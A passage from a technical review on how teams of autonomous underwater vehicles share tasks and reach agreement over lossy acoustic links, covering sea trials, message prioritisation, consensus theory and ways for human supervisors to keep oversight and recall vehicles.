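Pailhas and colleagues describe mine-search trials held off Portugal in September 2022, during two consecutive exercises. An AUV called MUSCLE surveyed large areas with a high-resolution sonar, and its onboard software picked out possible mines. A smaller AUV, BIONDo, identified objects using an acoustic camera with a maximum range of 15 m. Together they carried out the whole sequence from survey to identification. German, Italian and British organizations also took part. The common messages allowed different vehicles to work together without extensive preparation.

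This is good evidence that standard tasking messages work at sea, but it offers little evidence of how vehicles allocate tasks among themselves over acoustic links. The CATL messages went through a central server into CMRE's command network, which showed all compatible vehicles on one live display. This is convenient for supervisors because every message on the network passes through one place. Pailhas and colleagues do not report how many tasks the vehicles chose for themselves or how the system coped with lost messages.

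During the second exercise, Dynamic Messenger 22, the operations centre used the same network to send new high-level tasks to a team of anti-submarine vehicles, according to slides by CMRE (2023). The humans set the goal, and the team's own software controlled its cooperative missions.

A team can allocate only the tasks on its list, and in a mine search that list depends on which targets the detection software finds. In the mine-search trials, the established software found 28% of the targets. A newer detector found 56%, but it needed too much computing power to run in real time aboard MUSCLE, so the researchers ran it afterwards. A supervisor could therefore see every task completed even though many mines had been missed and never added to the list.

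### Learned coordination

Much recent research replaces hand-written bidding rules with policies learned through multi-agent reinforcement learning. A simulated team tries different actions and receives a reward for results such as covering an area quickly. The software then adjusts each vehicle's neural network to make the actions that led to rewards more likely.

Developers train most of these policies with information that a real team would not have. A second network, the critic, receives the state of the whole simulated team and scores each vehicle's action. The developers remove the critic after training, and each vehicle then acts on its own observations and whatever messages it receives. The critic makes training more stable, but it does not prepare the vehicles for missing messages unless the simulation also withholds them. The 2026 CBBA study notes that learned methods for cooperative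 search and tracking typically rely on an abstract model of communication.

Few developers have tested learned team policies over real modems. Xu and colleagues warn that learned controllers can behave unexpectedly in conditions they were not trained for, particularly on long missions and in teams. To reduce this risk, developers often vary the simulated water forces, thruster behaviour and sensor noise during training. They could vary packet loss, outages and slot delays in the same way. Some researchers already train policies to decide when to transmit and what to send.

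Learned policies are also harder to supervise. An engineer can work out by hand why B won the west area in the example, but a neural network's choice may have no such short explanation. One compromise would be to use learning only to estimate each vehicle's travel time or chance of success, and to assign the tasks through an ordinary auction. The supervisor could then at least see the bids and check that the lowest one won.

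### What a supervisor can approve

A supervisor can approve the bidding rule and the task list before the mission, or approve each award during it.

Approving each award keeps the supervisor closer to the team's actual decisions, but it takes time. In the example team, sending an award to the gateway and getting the approval back takes about three minutes on average, even if both sides keep repeating their messages and the supervisor answers immediately. An AUV can either wait, losing those three minutes on every task, or set off and travel 270 m before the approval arrives. A submarine at 5 m/s would move 900 m in the same time.

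Approving the rule in advance avoids this delay, and some rules are easy to inspect. In an October 2023 trial off Elba, CMRE's anti-submarine vehicles cooperated using behaviour trees, according to CMRE's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that a vehicle works through repeatedly, and a supervisor could read it before the dive.

But the same rule can produce different allocations depending on which packets arrive. In the two-area example, whether an area went unsearched or was searched twice depended on what a vehicle does when it hears no award. A supervisor's approval would therefore need to cover how long a vehicle waits for an answer and when it may take over a silent teammate's work, as well as the formula for calculating bids.

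The task list has a similar problem, because vehicles add to it as they find things. A supervisor cannot approve work on a contact before it is found, but can approve a type of task within limits, such as using a camera to identify any mine-like object inside a marked area. Placing an explosive charge beside the object could be a separate type of task that no vehicle may award to itself or a teammate.

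## Deciding what to send and when

Bids, tracks, map updates and requests for approval all have to share the same few packets. Toby Schneider, who took part in at least fifteen sea trials, writes that the data people want from a team of AUVs almost always exceed what the channel can carry (*Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, 2013). So each vehicle has to choose what to send, and those choices determine what the supervisor can know.

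### What a message is worth

One way to choose is to give each possible message a value:

value = chance of arrival × gain if it arrives − cost

The gain from sending a message is the expected improvement in the team's performance. A vehicle weighs this against the slot time another message could have used, the battery drain from transmitting, and the risk that an adversary may hear the signal. Williamson, Gerding and Jennings (2008), in *A principled information valuation for communications during multi-agent coordination*, likewise propose weighing a message's value against the drawbacks of sending it, including in settings where communicating is dangerous.

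Suppose vehicle A in the example team is helping track a submarine that has just turned. It has three messages ready: a 30-byte track update, a 28-byte status message with its position, and a 20-byte health report showing that its battery is draining faster than planned. Any two fit into its 64-byte packet, but not all three. The designers measure a message's gain in minutes of tracking the team would otherwise lose, and they count each message sent as a loss of half a minute. Each message has an even chance of reaching the teammate that needs it.

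| Message | Gain if it arrives | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Track update | 6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Position | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Health report | 1 minute | 0 |

The health report is worth little because a teammate can take over when A has to leave, so A sends the other two. A minute later, A doesn't know whether they arrived. A second copy of the track update is worth 6 × ½ × ½ − ½ = 1 minute, which is still more than the health report. If A has a new track and position every minute, it may never send the health report.

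### Sending only what is new

In event-triggered sending, a vehicle transmits only when what it would report differs from what its teammates expect by more than a threshold. Suppose vehicle A's teammates assume that it is holding its last reported course and speed. A makes the same prediction and sends a correction only if it is more than 50 m ahead of or behind the predicted position. If every message gets through, teammates who hear nothing can infer that A is within 50 m of that position.

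This makes silence informative. If a teammate's prediction has a standard deviation of 50 m before A's slot and A sends nothing, the teammate can rule out errors larger than 50 m, which reduces the standard deviation to 27 m.

Packet loss makes silence ambiguous, because a correction may have been sent and lost. If the link loses half its packets, this happens in 19% of silences, and the correct standard deviation after a silence is 42 m. A teammate that still assumes 27 m underestimates the uncertainty.

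Xu, Mo and Xie (2018) point out in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule* that the receiver needs to tell silence from loss only when the decision to send depends on the measurement itself. If a vehicle sends on a fixed schedule, or whenever its calculated uncertainty passes a limit, its silence carries no information about what it has measured.

*Multi-Sensor Scheduling for State Estimation with Event-Based, Stochastic Triggers* (2015) replaces the sharp threshold with a random rule that makes a sensor more likely to send larger measurements. A Kalman filter can then treat silence as a measurement of zero with extra noise. But on a lossy link, the sensor may have sent nothing or its message may have been lost, and an exact filter has to keep both possibilities for every silent slot, which gives 1,024 possible histories after ten slots.

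In *Cooperative Robot Localization Using Event-Triggered Estimation*, Iglesias Echevarria (2017) simulated two robots that shared position measurements. With perfect links, sending half the measurements was almost as accurate as sending them all. When packets were lost, the robots treated the losses as deliberate silence, and their real errors exceeded their stated uncertainty. When only 20% of messages arrived, the robots did better if they inferred nothing from silence.

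A vehicle could avoid the ambiguity by sending one byte in its slot to say that it has nothing to report. If a teammate decodes nothing, it can then treat the message as missed. The byte takes little slot time, but sending it gives up some of the energy saved and exposure avoided by staying silent.

Silence is even harder for a supervisor to interpret, because a vehicle that is following its plan and one that has sunk are both silent. The supervisor may also have an outdated plan. Suppose vehicle A tells its teammates about a new route, but the gateway misses the packet. A then follows the new route exactly, so it has nothing to report, and the supervisor takes its silence to mean that it is still on the old route.

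### Predicting which messages will matter

A threshold measures how surprising a message is, which may have little to do with whether it would change what anyone does. Best, Forrai and colleagues (2018), in *Planning-Aware Communication for Decentralised Multi-Robot Coordination*, have each robot work out which of its teammates' plans it needs to know:

1. The robot keeps a probability for each route that a teammate might take, based on the teammate's last message.
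2. It simulates how the teammate's plan may have changed since then.
3. It calculates how much its own expected reward varies across those possible plans.
4. It schedules the fewest requests that will keep this variation below a set limit over the next few rounds of planning.

In the main test, eight simulated robots planned routes past obstacles to collect rewards.

| Messages exchanged | Share of the reward collected |
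|---|---|
| All | 76.7% |
| 20%, planned four rounds ahead | 76.3% |
| 20%, planned one round ahead | 74.5% |
| 20%, at random | 68.9% |
| None | 33.0% |

The planned requests did almost as well as full communication because the robots concentrated them where they mattered. Two robots whose areas overlapped exchanged plans in 62% of rounds, while an isolated robot received requests in only 11%.

The savings would probably be smaller under water. A request and its reply each need a slot, so an answer could take a minute or more. The method also limits each exchange to two robots, although an acoustic broadcast can reach the whole team. Best and colleagues leave broadcasting to future work.

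*Optimizing Multi-Robot Communication under Bandwidth Constraints* (Marcotte, Wang and colleagues, 2020) deals with what to put in a message of limited size. A robot simulates its teammates' next moves with and without a particular observation, and takes the difference in team reward as the observation's value. It repeats this with different guesses about the map and what its teammates know, and accepts or rejects observations one at a time.

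In simulations of five robots crossing an unknown grid, a variant of the method that decided only when to send everything achieved about 85% of the benefit of full sharing while sending less than 10% of the observations. Another variant, which also chose which observations to send, achieved about 55% of the benefit with less than 1% of them.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Marcotte and colleagues excluded maps on which communication made no difference, and every message arrived. The method also scores each observation separately, so it may leave out two that are useful only together. When the team had a fixed total bandwidth, the benefit shrank as the team grew from two robots to ten, because a robot with an important observation had to wait its turn, as vehicles using TDMA do.

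A more recent planner, *CoCoPlan* (2026), schedules a team's tasks together with when and where the team will re-establish contact. It cut communication by 58.6% and completed 22.4% more tasks than earlier methods, but again not under water.

### Fitting more into a packet

Compression can make some of these choices unnecessary. Software usually stores a number in 32 or 64 bits, however few values it can take. The Dynamic Compact Control Language (DCCL), which Schneider and Schmidt (2010) introduced in *The Dynamic Compact Control Language*, uses only as many bits as the possible values require. The designer specifies each field's minimum, maximum and number of decimal places, p. The field then takes

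log₂((max − min) × 10ᵖ + 1) bits, rounded up.

Ocean salinity, for example, lies between 25 and 40. To two decimal places, that range has 1,501 possible values, which fit into 11 bits. The time of day takes 17 bits, because the software sends only the seconds since midnight and assumes the message will arrive within half a day.

In *Goby-Acomms version 2*, Schneider and Schmidt describe a message that holds ten sets of depth, temperature and salinity readings in 35 bytes, compared with 81 in a common general-purpose format. They also gave the most likely positions the shortest codes. This reduced the average size of positions recorded by an AUV in the Tyrrhenian Sea from 96 bits to about nine.

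In the example team, A could give its position to the nearest metre within a 10 km square in 28 bits. Depth to 200 m, heading in two-degree steps and eight status flags would take another 24 bits. This would shrink the status message from 28 bytes to seven, leaving room for the health report.

But tight limits can hide an emergency. In the version Schneider describes, an optional value outside its range is received as missing. If A sank below 200 m, its depth would disappear from the supervisor's display.

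GobySoft now maintains DCCL as an open-source project for acoustic, satellite and low-frequency radio links. NATO's CATL tasking messages also use DCCL, according to *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026).

### Changing depth for a better link

That sea trial tested moving the vehicles as another way to get more messages through. Sound bends toward depths where it travels more slowly, so a layer where sound speed is at a minimum can carry a signal farther. On 19 November 2025, Cosimo and colleagues tried to use such a layer off La Spezia, in about 108 m of water. Three AUVs took part, but one served as a surface buoy and only the other two changed depth.

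1. With both AUVs at arbitrary depths, the follower sent 100 packets of 64 bytes over about eight and a half minutes.
2. An operator on the support ship listened through the buoy and, once the packets had stopped, sent the order to begin.
3. The leader dived to 40 m, measuring the speed of sound, and chose the depth where sound was slowest. This was about 14 to 16 m.
4. The leader rose to near the surface. On its way back down, it broadcast the chosen depth every five seconds, so that a follower with poor reception had several chances to decode it.
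5. The follower moved to that depth and sent another 100 packets.

| Starting distance | Packets received before | Packets received after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

Cosimo and colleagues report measurable gains at about 1 km and negligible differences at shorter range, but their counts don't support this well. The gains, two and six packets in 100, could easily be due to chance, and the losses at shorter range are far too large to be negligible.

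Depth may not explain those losses, because reception also depended on which way the vehicles faced, which the researchers did not control, and currents could have changed the distance between the vehicles after they dived. In a simulation of the same conditions, changing depth removed more than 95% of packet errors at 1 km, but at sea over 80% of packets still failed to arrive at that range. The trial is better evidence that the software works on real vehicles than that changing depth reduces packet loss.

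The operator decided when to start the procedure, but the leader's software chose the depth. Supervision also limited the experiment, because the vehicles had to stay within the area that the ship's Wi-Fi link to the buoy allowed.

### Staying hidden

A stronger signal is also easier for an adversary to detect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* that covert underwater vehicles now mostly work alone for this reason. They simulate a team that tries to cooperate without being detected by a passive listener.

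In one model, a master AUV surfaces to receive a task from shore, dives, and chooses which vehicles will take part. Each chosen vehicle then repeatedly adjusts its route and transmit power. More power helps teammates decode its messages but also makes them easier for a listener to detect. Reinforcement learning trains both the master's choices and the other vehicles' adjustments. The listener stays in one place, whereas a real submarine would move, and there was no trial at sea.

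Transmitting at low power also makes the team harder to supervise. If sound spreads equally in all directions, reaching a gateway 2 km away takes 16 times the power needed to reach a teammate at 500 m, even before accounting for absorption. A team that transmits just loudly enough for its own members may therefore be inaudible to the gateway as well as to the adversary. In the simulated mission, the master has a reliable link to shore only while at the surface.

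### Making room for the supervisor

A scheme that scores messages only by team performance sends the supervisor little, because a report to the supervisor raises the score only if it is likely to bring back a useful instruction. In Best and colleagues' simulation, the isolated robot received the fewest requests, so a supervisor who relied on the team's own traffic would hear least about that robot. Best and colleagues mention telemetry and emergency-stop signals only as traffic that congests the channel.

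Designers could reserve some of the link's capacity for reports to the supervisor. A short report could give the vehicle's current task (one of 64), the plan's version number (up to 255), the battery level and the minutes since the last independent position fix (up to 1,023). In DCCL, these take 31 bits, which fit in four bytes. Including this report in every packet would use about 6% of the example team's capacity, and the gateway would decode one from each vehicle every two minutes on average. Reserving every fifth packet for reports instead would use 20% of the capacity and deliver one only every ten minutes, but each report could contain much more.

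Reserved space is predictable, but a vehicle uses it even when nothing has changed, and it can't expand the space in an emergency. Schneider considers it wasteful to fix the content before launch, because the designer has to plan for the worst link.

Another remedy is to give the supervisor's knowledge an explicit value. Suppose the designers decide that informing the supervisor is worth another two minutes for A's track update, one for its position and eight for its health report. With the same chance of arrival and cost, the three messages are then worth 3.5, 1.5 and 4 minutes, so A sends the health report and the track update. Someone has to decide how many minutes of tracking the supervisor's knowledge is worth, which is a judgement about responsibility as much as engineering. The vehicle also needs confirmations from the gateway to tell what the supervisor already knows.

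Schneider's message queue comes close to this. It gives each type of message a priority of

P = V × (time since last sent) / (time to live)

where V is the base value and the time to live is how long a message stays useful. Schneider's reason for raising the priority over time is that operators become more worried about a vehicle the longer they go without a status message. If A's three messages had base values of 6, 3 and 1 and the same time to live, the health report would replace the position in every fourth packet. The gateway would then receive it about every eight minutes. But a type with a low value can still lose out, and in one of Schneider's examples the sensor data never got a turn.

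Vehicles have used versions of two of these remedies at sea. Regular status reports are common, as in Walls and Eustice's trials, and Schneider and Schmidt count at least a dozen field trials with the first version of the software that contains the queue.

However, Schneider measured the queue's benefit only in a simulation with invented demand for each type of message. The queue did better than a fixed order of priority when demand for missing types rose quickly, and worse when it rose slowly. Neither that simulation nor the sea trials tested whether a supervisor understood the team better. A trial could test this by asking the supervisor at set times where each vehicle was and what it was doing, then comparing the answers with the vehicles' logs.

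## What agreement can and cannot be guaranteed

Choosing messages well makes the vehicles and the supervisor more likely to hold the same information, but it can't guarantee that they do. How close a team can get to certainty depends on the kind of agreement it needs. The easiest is for the vehicles' estimates of a quantity, such as the speed of the current, to move closer together. Getting every vehicle to make the same choice, such as which of two areas to search, is harder. The hardest is common knowledge of that choice, which requires every vehicle to know the choice, to know that every vehicle knows it, and so on without end.

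### Averaging estimates

Suppose the four AUVs in the example team estimate the current at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s and want to settle on the average. In the standard consensus algorithm, each vehicle keeps moving its value toward the values it receives:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is vehicle i's value, the sum covers the teammates it can hear, and the gain aᵢⱼ sets how strongly it responds to vehicle j. If each pair of vehicles responds equally in both directions, each exchange raises one value by as much as it lowers the other, so the total never changes. The values can therefore only meet at their starting average, 0.25 m/s. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that they do meet there if the links connect the whole team, directly or through teammates.

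Vehicles can agree on a wrong value. If a stuck sensor keeps one vehicle's value constant, all the others converge on it. Two stuck sensors with different readings prevent agreement. A single bad reading distorts the median less than the average. If the estimates are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.1 m/s, the average is 0.7 m/s but the median is 0.25 m/s. In *Dynamic Median Consensus for Marine Multi-Robot Systems Using Acoustic Communication*, Vasiljević, Petrović and colleagues (2022) propose a way for underwater robots that monitor the sea to agree on a median over acoustic links.

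### How much delay averaging tolerates

Late messages make vehicles respond to differences that no longer exist, so they can overshoot. Suppose every message takes a time τ to arrive, and each vehicle compares it with the value it held itself at the time of sending:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ(t − τ) − xᵢ(t − τ))

Olfati-Saber and Murray proved in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) that the values converge on the average if, and only if,

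τ < π/(2λ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's weighted Laplacian. This matrix has the total gain of each vehicle's links on its diagonal and the negative of each link's gain elsewhere. For four AUVs that all hear each other and use the same gain a, it is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3a | −a | −a | −a |
| B | −a | 3a | −a | −a |
| C | −a | −a | 3a | −a |
| D | −a | −a | −a | 3a |

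Its eigenvalues are 0 and 4a, so λ is 4a. With a delay of 60 seconds, the gain a must stay below π/480, or about 0.0065 per second. At that limit, the estimates would keep swinging above and below the average, completing one cycle every four minutes. The highest gain that avoids swings altogether is about a quarter of the limit, and at that gain the differences shrink by roughly half each minute.

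Fewer links allow a higher gain but slow agreement. If the four AUVs form a chain in which each hears only its neighbours, λ falls to 3.4a and the gain limit rises to 0.0077 per second. But the speed of agreement also depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which falls from 4a to 0.6a.

The bound assumes a fixed network, continuous exchange, no losses and the same delay on every link. The example team meets none of these conditions. Its vehicles transmit once a minute, and the latest value a vehicle has from a teammate may be anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes old. The figure of 0.0065 is therefore a rough guide to how cautiously the vehicles must adjust their values, and it does not guarantee that they will agree.

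A small change to the rule removes the limit on delay. Moreau proves in *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms* that if each vehicle compares the delayed values with its own current value, the team converges however long the delay. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that this version does not generally preserve the average, so the value the team agrees on is harder to predict. The designer has to choose between this version and the original rule, which gives a predictable result but needs short delays.

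### Intermittent links and lost packets

Vehicles can also converge without ever being connected all at once. Moreau (2003), in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, studies vehicles that replace their value with a weighted average of their own and any they have just received. A new value lies between the old ones, so the gap between the team's highest and lowest values can't widen. The vehicles converge if, within every period of some fixed length, the links that worked together form a path from at least one vehicle to all the others. One-way links are enough, but if all links are two-way whenever they work, the periods can grow without limit.

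With one-way links, the fixed length matters. Suppose B alternates between hearing only A and hearing only C, in long turns that keep getting longer, and reports back to each just before switching to the other. By then B's value nearly matches the one it has been hearing, so A and C learn almost nothing about each other and may never agree. If A stopped sending to B, all three would converge. Moreau likewise observes that more communication can prevent agreement.

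When messages are lost at random, no period is long enough to guarantee that they will get through. According to earlier work described in *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination* (2011), the vehicles still converge with probability 1, though not necessarily to the average of their starting values.

Suppose vehicles A and B must agree on a search depth, starting from 10 m and 20 m respectively. In each round they exchange values, and each moves halfway to the value it receives. If both messages arrive, both vehicles settle on 15 m. If B's message is lost, B moves to 15 m while A stays at 10 m, and a successful exchange in the next round brings both to 12.5 m. If A's message is lost instead, they end up at 17.5 m. If each message has a 50% chance of arriving, the final depth averages 15 m, with a standard deviation of 2.2 m.

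Uneven packet losses cause the shift in the average. *Decentralized Event-Triggered Consensus over Unreliable Communication Networks* (2015) shows that a modified rule can preserve the average if all receivers miss the same packets, but not in general if they miss different ones. Underwater, reception usually differs from link to link.

In an algorithm called push-sum, each vehicle divides its value into shares and sends them to teammates, so a lost packet removes a share from the team's total. One remedy is for messages to carry running totals. *On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (2016) analyses a version that does this by recording the totals sent and delivered over each link. If A sends B shares of 3, 2 and 4, its messages give the totals 3, 5 and 9. If B misses the second message, it subtracts 3 from 9 and gets 6, the sum of the lost share and the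 new one. *HARQ-based Quantized Average Consensus over Unreliable Directed Network Topologies* (2025) presents a method that reaches the exact average in a finite number of steps, but it assumes an error-free feedback channel beside every lossy link, which acoustic modems don't provide.

Without such a remedy, a supervisor who knows the starting values and the rule can't calculate the result, because it depends on which packets arrived. But the result must lie between the lowest and highest starting values. In the depth example, the supervisor could approve the whole range from 10 to 20 m before the dive, and the team could not settle on a depth outside it.

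### Consensus experiments with underwater vehicles

Klein, Bettale and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Underwater Multivehicle Control with Limited Communication*, tested a consensus rule on three fin-driven robots, each about half a metre long, in a freshwater tank 6 m long. The robots had to point in the same direction. Ordinary averaging handles angles badly, since it would turn robots heading 1 and 359 degrees toward 180 degrees. Klein and colleagues instead used

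new θ = θ + KΔT sin(θ_b − θ)

where θ is the receiver's heading, θ_b is the heading it has just received, K is the gain and ΔT is the time between broadcasts. They proved that, if every robot receives every broadcast and the robots take turns at random, the aligned state is stable only when KΔT is between 0 and 2. With ΔT at half a second, they set K to 1 per second. At one broadcast a minute, K would have to be at least 30 times lower.

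The robots started with headings about 65 degrees apart. Each compressed its heading into one byte and transmitted it four times in quick succession, but 40 to 60% of packets were still lost. Within the 30-second run, their compass readings agreed, but cameras around the tank showed that the robots were not fully aligned. Magnetic fields from the building and the tank had shifted the readings by different amounts in different places, an error that only an outside observer could detect.

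In a second test, the robots had to spread their headings so that the team's average position would stay fixed. They came close, but two robots' headings crossed as they turned because one had received a broadcast that the other missed.

These robots communicated by short-range radio, so the tests show that the rule tolerates packet loss, but they don't show that it tolerates acoustic delays. Other researchers have designed rules for acoustic modems. *Consensus Protocol for Underwater Multi-Robot System Using Scheduled Acoustic Communication* (Arbanas, Petrović and Bogdan) adapts averaging to robots that take turns transmitting while they measure their surroundings over long periods. *Experimental assessment of a JANUS-based consensus protocol* (Wengle, Erstorp and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a protocol built on NATO's JANUS standard in a scenario where nodes agree on a description of the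 acoustic environment. In such uses, small errors matter little and nothing irreversible depends on exactly when the nodes agree.

### One choice for the whole team

When two AUVs prefer the west area and two prefer the east, all of them must settle on the same area. Averaging their preferences does not help them do this.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no rule can guarantee this if messages can take any length of time, the vehicles have no clocks, and one vehicle may stop without warning. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

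1. At least one combination of starting votes leaves the outcome open. If the votes always fixed the outcome, there would be two combinations that differ in a single vehicle's vote but lead to different outcomes. If that vehicle stopped before sending anything, its teammates could not tell the two combinations apart, so they would have to decide the same way in both.
2. While the outcome is open, the next message due can always arrive at a point that leaves it open. Otherwise, everything would at some point depend on the order in which one vehicle received its messages. If that vehicle stopped, the others would have to decide without knowing the order.
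3. Repeating step 2 delivers every message, yet the team never decides.

Such a run of bad timing may be very unlikely, and the theorem only means that a designer can't rule it out. The problem arises because nobody can tell a stopped vehicle from a slow one. If D is silent, its teammates may wait forever for a vehicle that has sunk, or go ahead and find that D has chosen differently.

Clocks help with this because sound crosses the example team's area in seconds, so a vehicle that hears nothing in D's slot knows that no message from that slot is still on its way. If links never failed, the others could treat D as stopped and decide without it. Fischer and colleagues note that solutions exist for systems with known timing. But a packet from D may also have been lost, so after a timeout the others can stop waiting but still don't know whether D is running or what it has decided.

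Fischer and colleagues show that, even without clocks, the team can always decide if more than half the vehicles are working at the start and none stops during the decision. For a team of four AUVs, this means at least three must be working at the start. A roll call before an important decision therefore removes some of the risk, but a vehicle can still fail between the roll call and the decision.

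Another option is to accept a decision that comes with probability 1 but has no deadline. Random choices can break a tie that a fixed rule might repeat forever. In a simplified version, four vehicles split between west and east each flip a coin and vote again. The chance that all four coins match is one in eight, so if all the votes arrive, the team needs eight rounds on average. At one round a minute, the team still has about a 2% chance of not having agreed after half an hour.

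### When the team splits

A partition splits the team into groups that cannot communicate with each other. Suppose vehicles A and B can receive messages from the gateway, but C and D are cut off behind a ridge. The supervisor withdraws permission to inspect a mine contact, and only A and B receive the order. When C reaches the contact, it has received the same messages as if the supervisor had issued no order, so it must act the same way in both cases. If it inspects the contact, it acts on a withdrawn permission. If its rule is to wait for confirmation, it also waits whenever it is cut off and the permission still stands.

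Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved this in general. They studied websites that keep copies of the same data on several computers. When messages between two groups of computers are lost, which is called a partition, the service can't both answer every request and ensure that every answer reflects the latest change. This is true even if the computers have synchronized clocks. It is also true of brief outages, because a single lost packet counts as a partition for as long as that packet matters.

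When a team splits into groups that can't communicate, it can handle each task differently, either continuing or waiting. Two groups that both keep surveying will at worst survey some areas twice, or each name a winner for the same task in a bundle auction. Waiting is safer for a task that nobody can undo. A common compromise is to let only a group with more than half the vehicles change the plan, since two such groups can't exist at once. But if the example team splits into two pairs, neither pair can change the plan.

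Clocks do help limit how long outdated information stays in use. In one of Gilbert and Lynch's schemes, a central computer numbers each change and keeps sending it until every other computer has confirmed it. A computer that gets no answer in time uses the highest-numbered version it has, even though it may be out of date. Once no messages have been lost for a set interval, every computer has the latest version. A gateway could number a supervisor's orders in the same way. But in the example team, the chance that all 20 links work during a given minute is about one in a million, so the gateway would have to keep resending each order rather than wait for an interval without losses.

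### The coordinated attack

Two AUVs that have to release a load at the same moment, or not at all, face the same problem as two generals camped on opposite hills with the enemy between them. The generals win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone is defeated. Neither will attack without a message from the other, and their only messenger may be captured on the way.

If general A sends "attack at dawn", A can't rely on B until B confirms. B, knowing this, can't rely on A until A confirms the confirmation. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that no number of confirmations is enough:

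1. Suppose a rule exists under which both generals attack or neither does, and neither attacks if no message arrives.
2. Of all the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest messages delivered beforehand. That number is at least one.
3. Suppose A sent the last message to be delivered. Now imagine that it is lost, along with anything B sends afterwards.
4. A receives exactly the same messages as before, so A still attacks.
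5. The rule ensures that neither attacks alone, so B attacks too.
6. They have now attacked with fewer messages delivered, which contradicts step 2. Under any such rule, therefore, the generals never attack.

The proof holds even if both generals have perfect clocks and every message happens to arrive, because it requires only that a message could be lost.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. A vehicle knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with its clock and the messages it has sent and received. Once the first message arrives, B knows the plan, and once the reply arrives, A knows that B knows it. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, but attacking safely requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. If messages can always be lost, they cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

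Some useful facts can still be common knowledge. If all the vehicles have accurate clocks, the time is common knowledge. The rules loaded into every vehicle before the dive can be too. Four AUVs loaded with an instruction to surface at 14:00 can therefore surface together without exchanging any packets.

### What repetition achieves

Most orders don't need certainty. Suppose the gateway in the example team broadcasts an order once a minute, and each AUV misses half the broadcasts. After n broadcasts, a given AUV has the order with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, and all four have it with probability

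(1 − (1/2)ⁿ)⁴

For nine broadcasts, this is (511/512)⁴, or 99.2%. Nine minutes are therefore enough for a 99% chance that the whole team has the order.

The gateway has no confirmation that the order arrived unless the AUVs report it. Each AUV that has the order can do so by setting one bit in every later packet it sends, but those packets can be lost too.

| Minutes | Chance that all four AUVs have the order | Chance that the gateway has heard all four confirm |
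|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 22% |
| 5 | 88% | 63% |
| 7 | 97% | 87% |
| 9 | 99.2% | 96% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

A supervisor who wants confirmation that every AUV has the order should therefore expect to wait about three minutes longer. Even then, the AUVs have no confirmation that the gateway received all their acknowledgments.

The number of broadcasts needed depends heavily on packet loss. At 20% loss, four would give the same 99% chance, and at 80% it would take 27. The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real outages last much longer than a minute. If ship noise has a 5% chance of blocking one AUV for the whole period, the chance of reaching every AUV can't exceed 95%, however often the gateway repeats the order.

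### Recalling the team

A recall order seldom requires the vehicles to act at the same moment. Each AUV can surface as soon as it decodes the order, whatever its teammates know. But these theorems rule out any guarantee that an order sent over a lossy link will bring up either all the vehicles or none.

The recall procedure therefore has to be safe when only some vehicles have received the order. If the followers depend on a leader for their positions, for instance, the leader could stay down until they have confirmed the recall or a set time has passed. Without the time limit, one sunken follower could keep the leader down until its battery ran out.

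The supervisor can come much closer to certainty by having the AUVs surface unless they are told to continue. Suppose each gateway broadcast gives them permission to continue for another 20 minutes, and an AUV whose permission runs out must surface. To recall the team, the gateway stops renewing the permission. Twenty minutes after its last broadcast, every working AUV will be surfacing, even if no packet has got through in the meantime. Packet loss can also make a vehicle surface early. This does not contradict the coordinated attack theorem, because the generals do nothing when no message arrives, whereas these vehicles surface. The scheme relies on the clocks and on a rule loaded before the dive, and it fails if vehicles can extend one another's permission.

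The drawback is false recalls. On an eight-hour mission with half of all packets lost independently, a 20-minute limit would bring up an AUV by mistake less than once in a thousand missions, while a 10-minute limit would do so on about 60% of missions. A half-hour outage would bring up every vehicle it affected under either limit, and surfacing may be unacceptable under ice or near an adversary.

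Twenty minutes is slow, so the gateway could also broadcast an explicit recall order every minute, which would reach most vehicles within a few minutes. The time limit would then matter only for vehicles that missed every broadcast.

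## What coordinated ocean glider fleets have shown

Underwater gliders routinely surface every few hours, so their supervisors need no special rule to bring them up. Oceanographers have therefore been able to run coordinated fleets for weeks at a time and publish how often people intervened and why. None of the naval trials described so far has such a record.

### How a glider moves and reports

A typical glider is about 2 m long and weighs about 50 kg. It reduces its volume to sink and increases it to rise, moving forward in a sawtooth path. The Slocum, a common type, steers with a rudder, while the Spray steers by shifting weight to one side so that it banks.

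Gliders travel at only 0.3 to 0.5 m/s through the water, and their dead reckoning is wrong by 10 to 20% of the distance travelled. When a glider surfaces, it gets a GPS fix and attributes the difference between its estimated and actual positions to the average current during the dive. A difference of 1 km after three hours, for example, implies a current of 0.09 m/s. The glider then sends its measurements by satellite and receives new waypoints.

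This takes five to ten minutes, according to Darvariu, Reed and colleagues' *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026). In bad weather, several transfers of instructions can fail in a row, and the glider then follows the last set it received, which may be well out of date.

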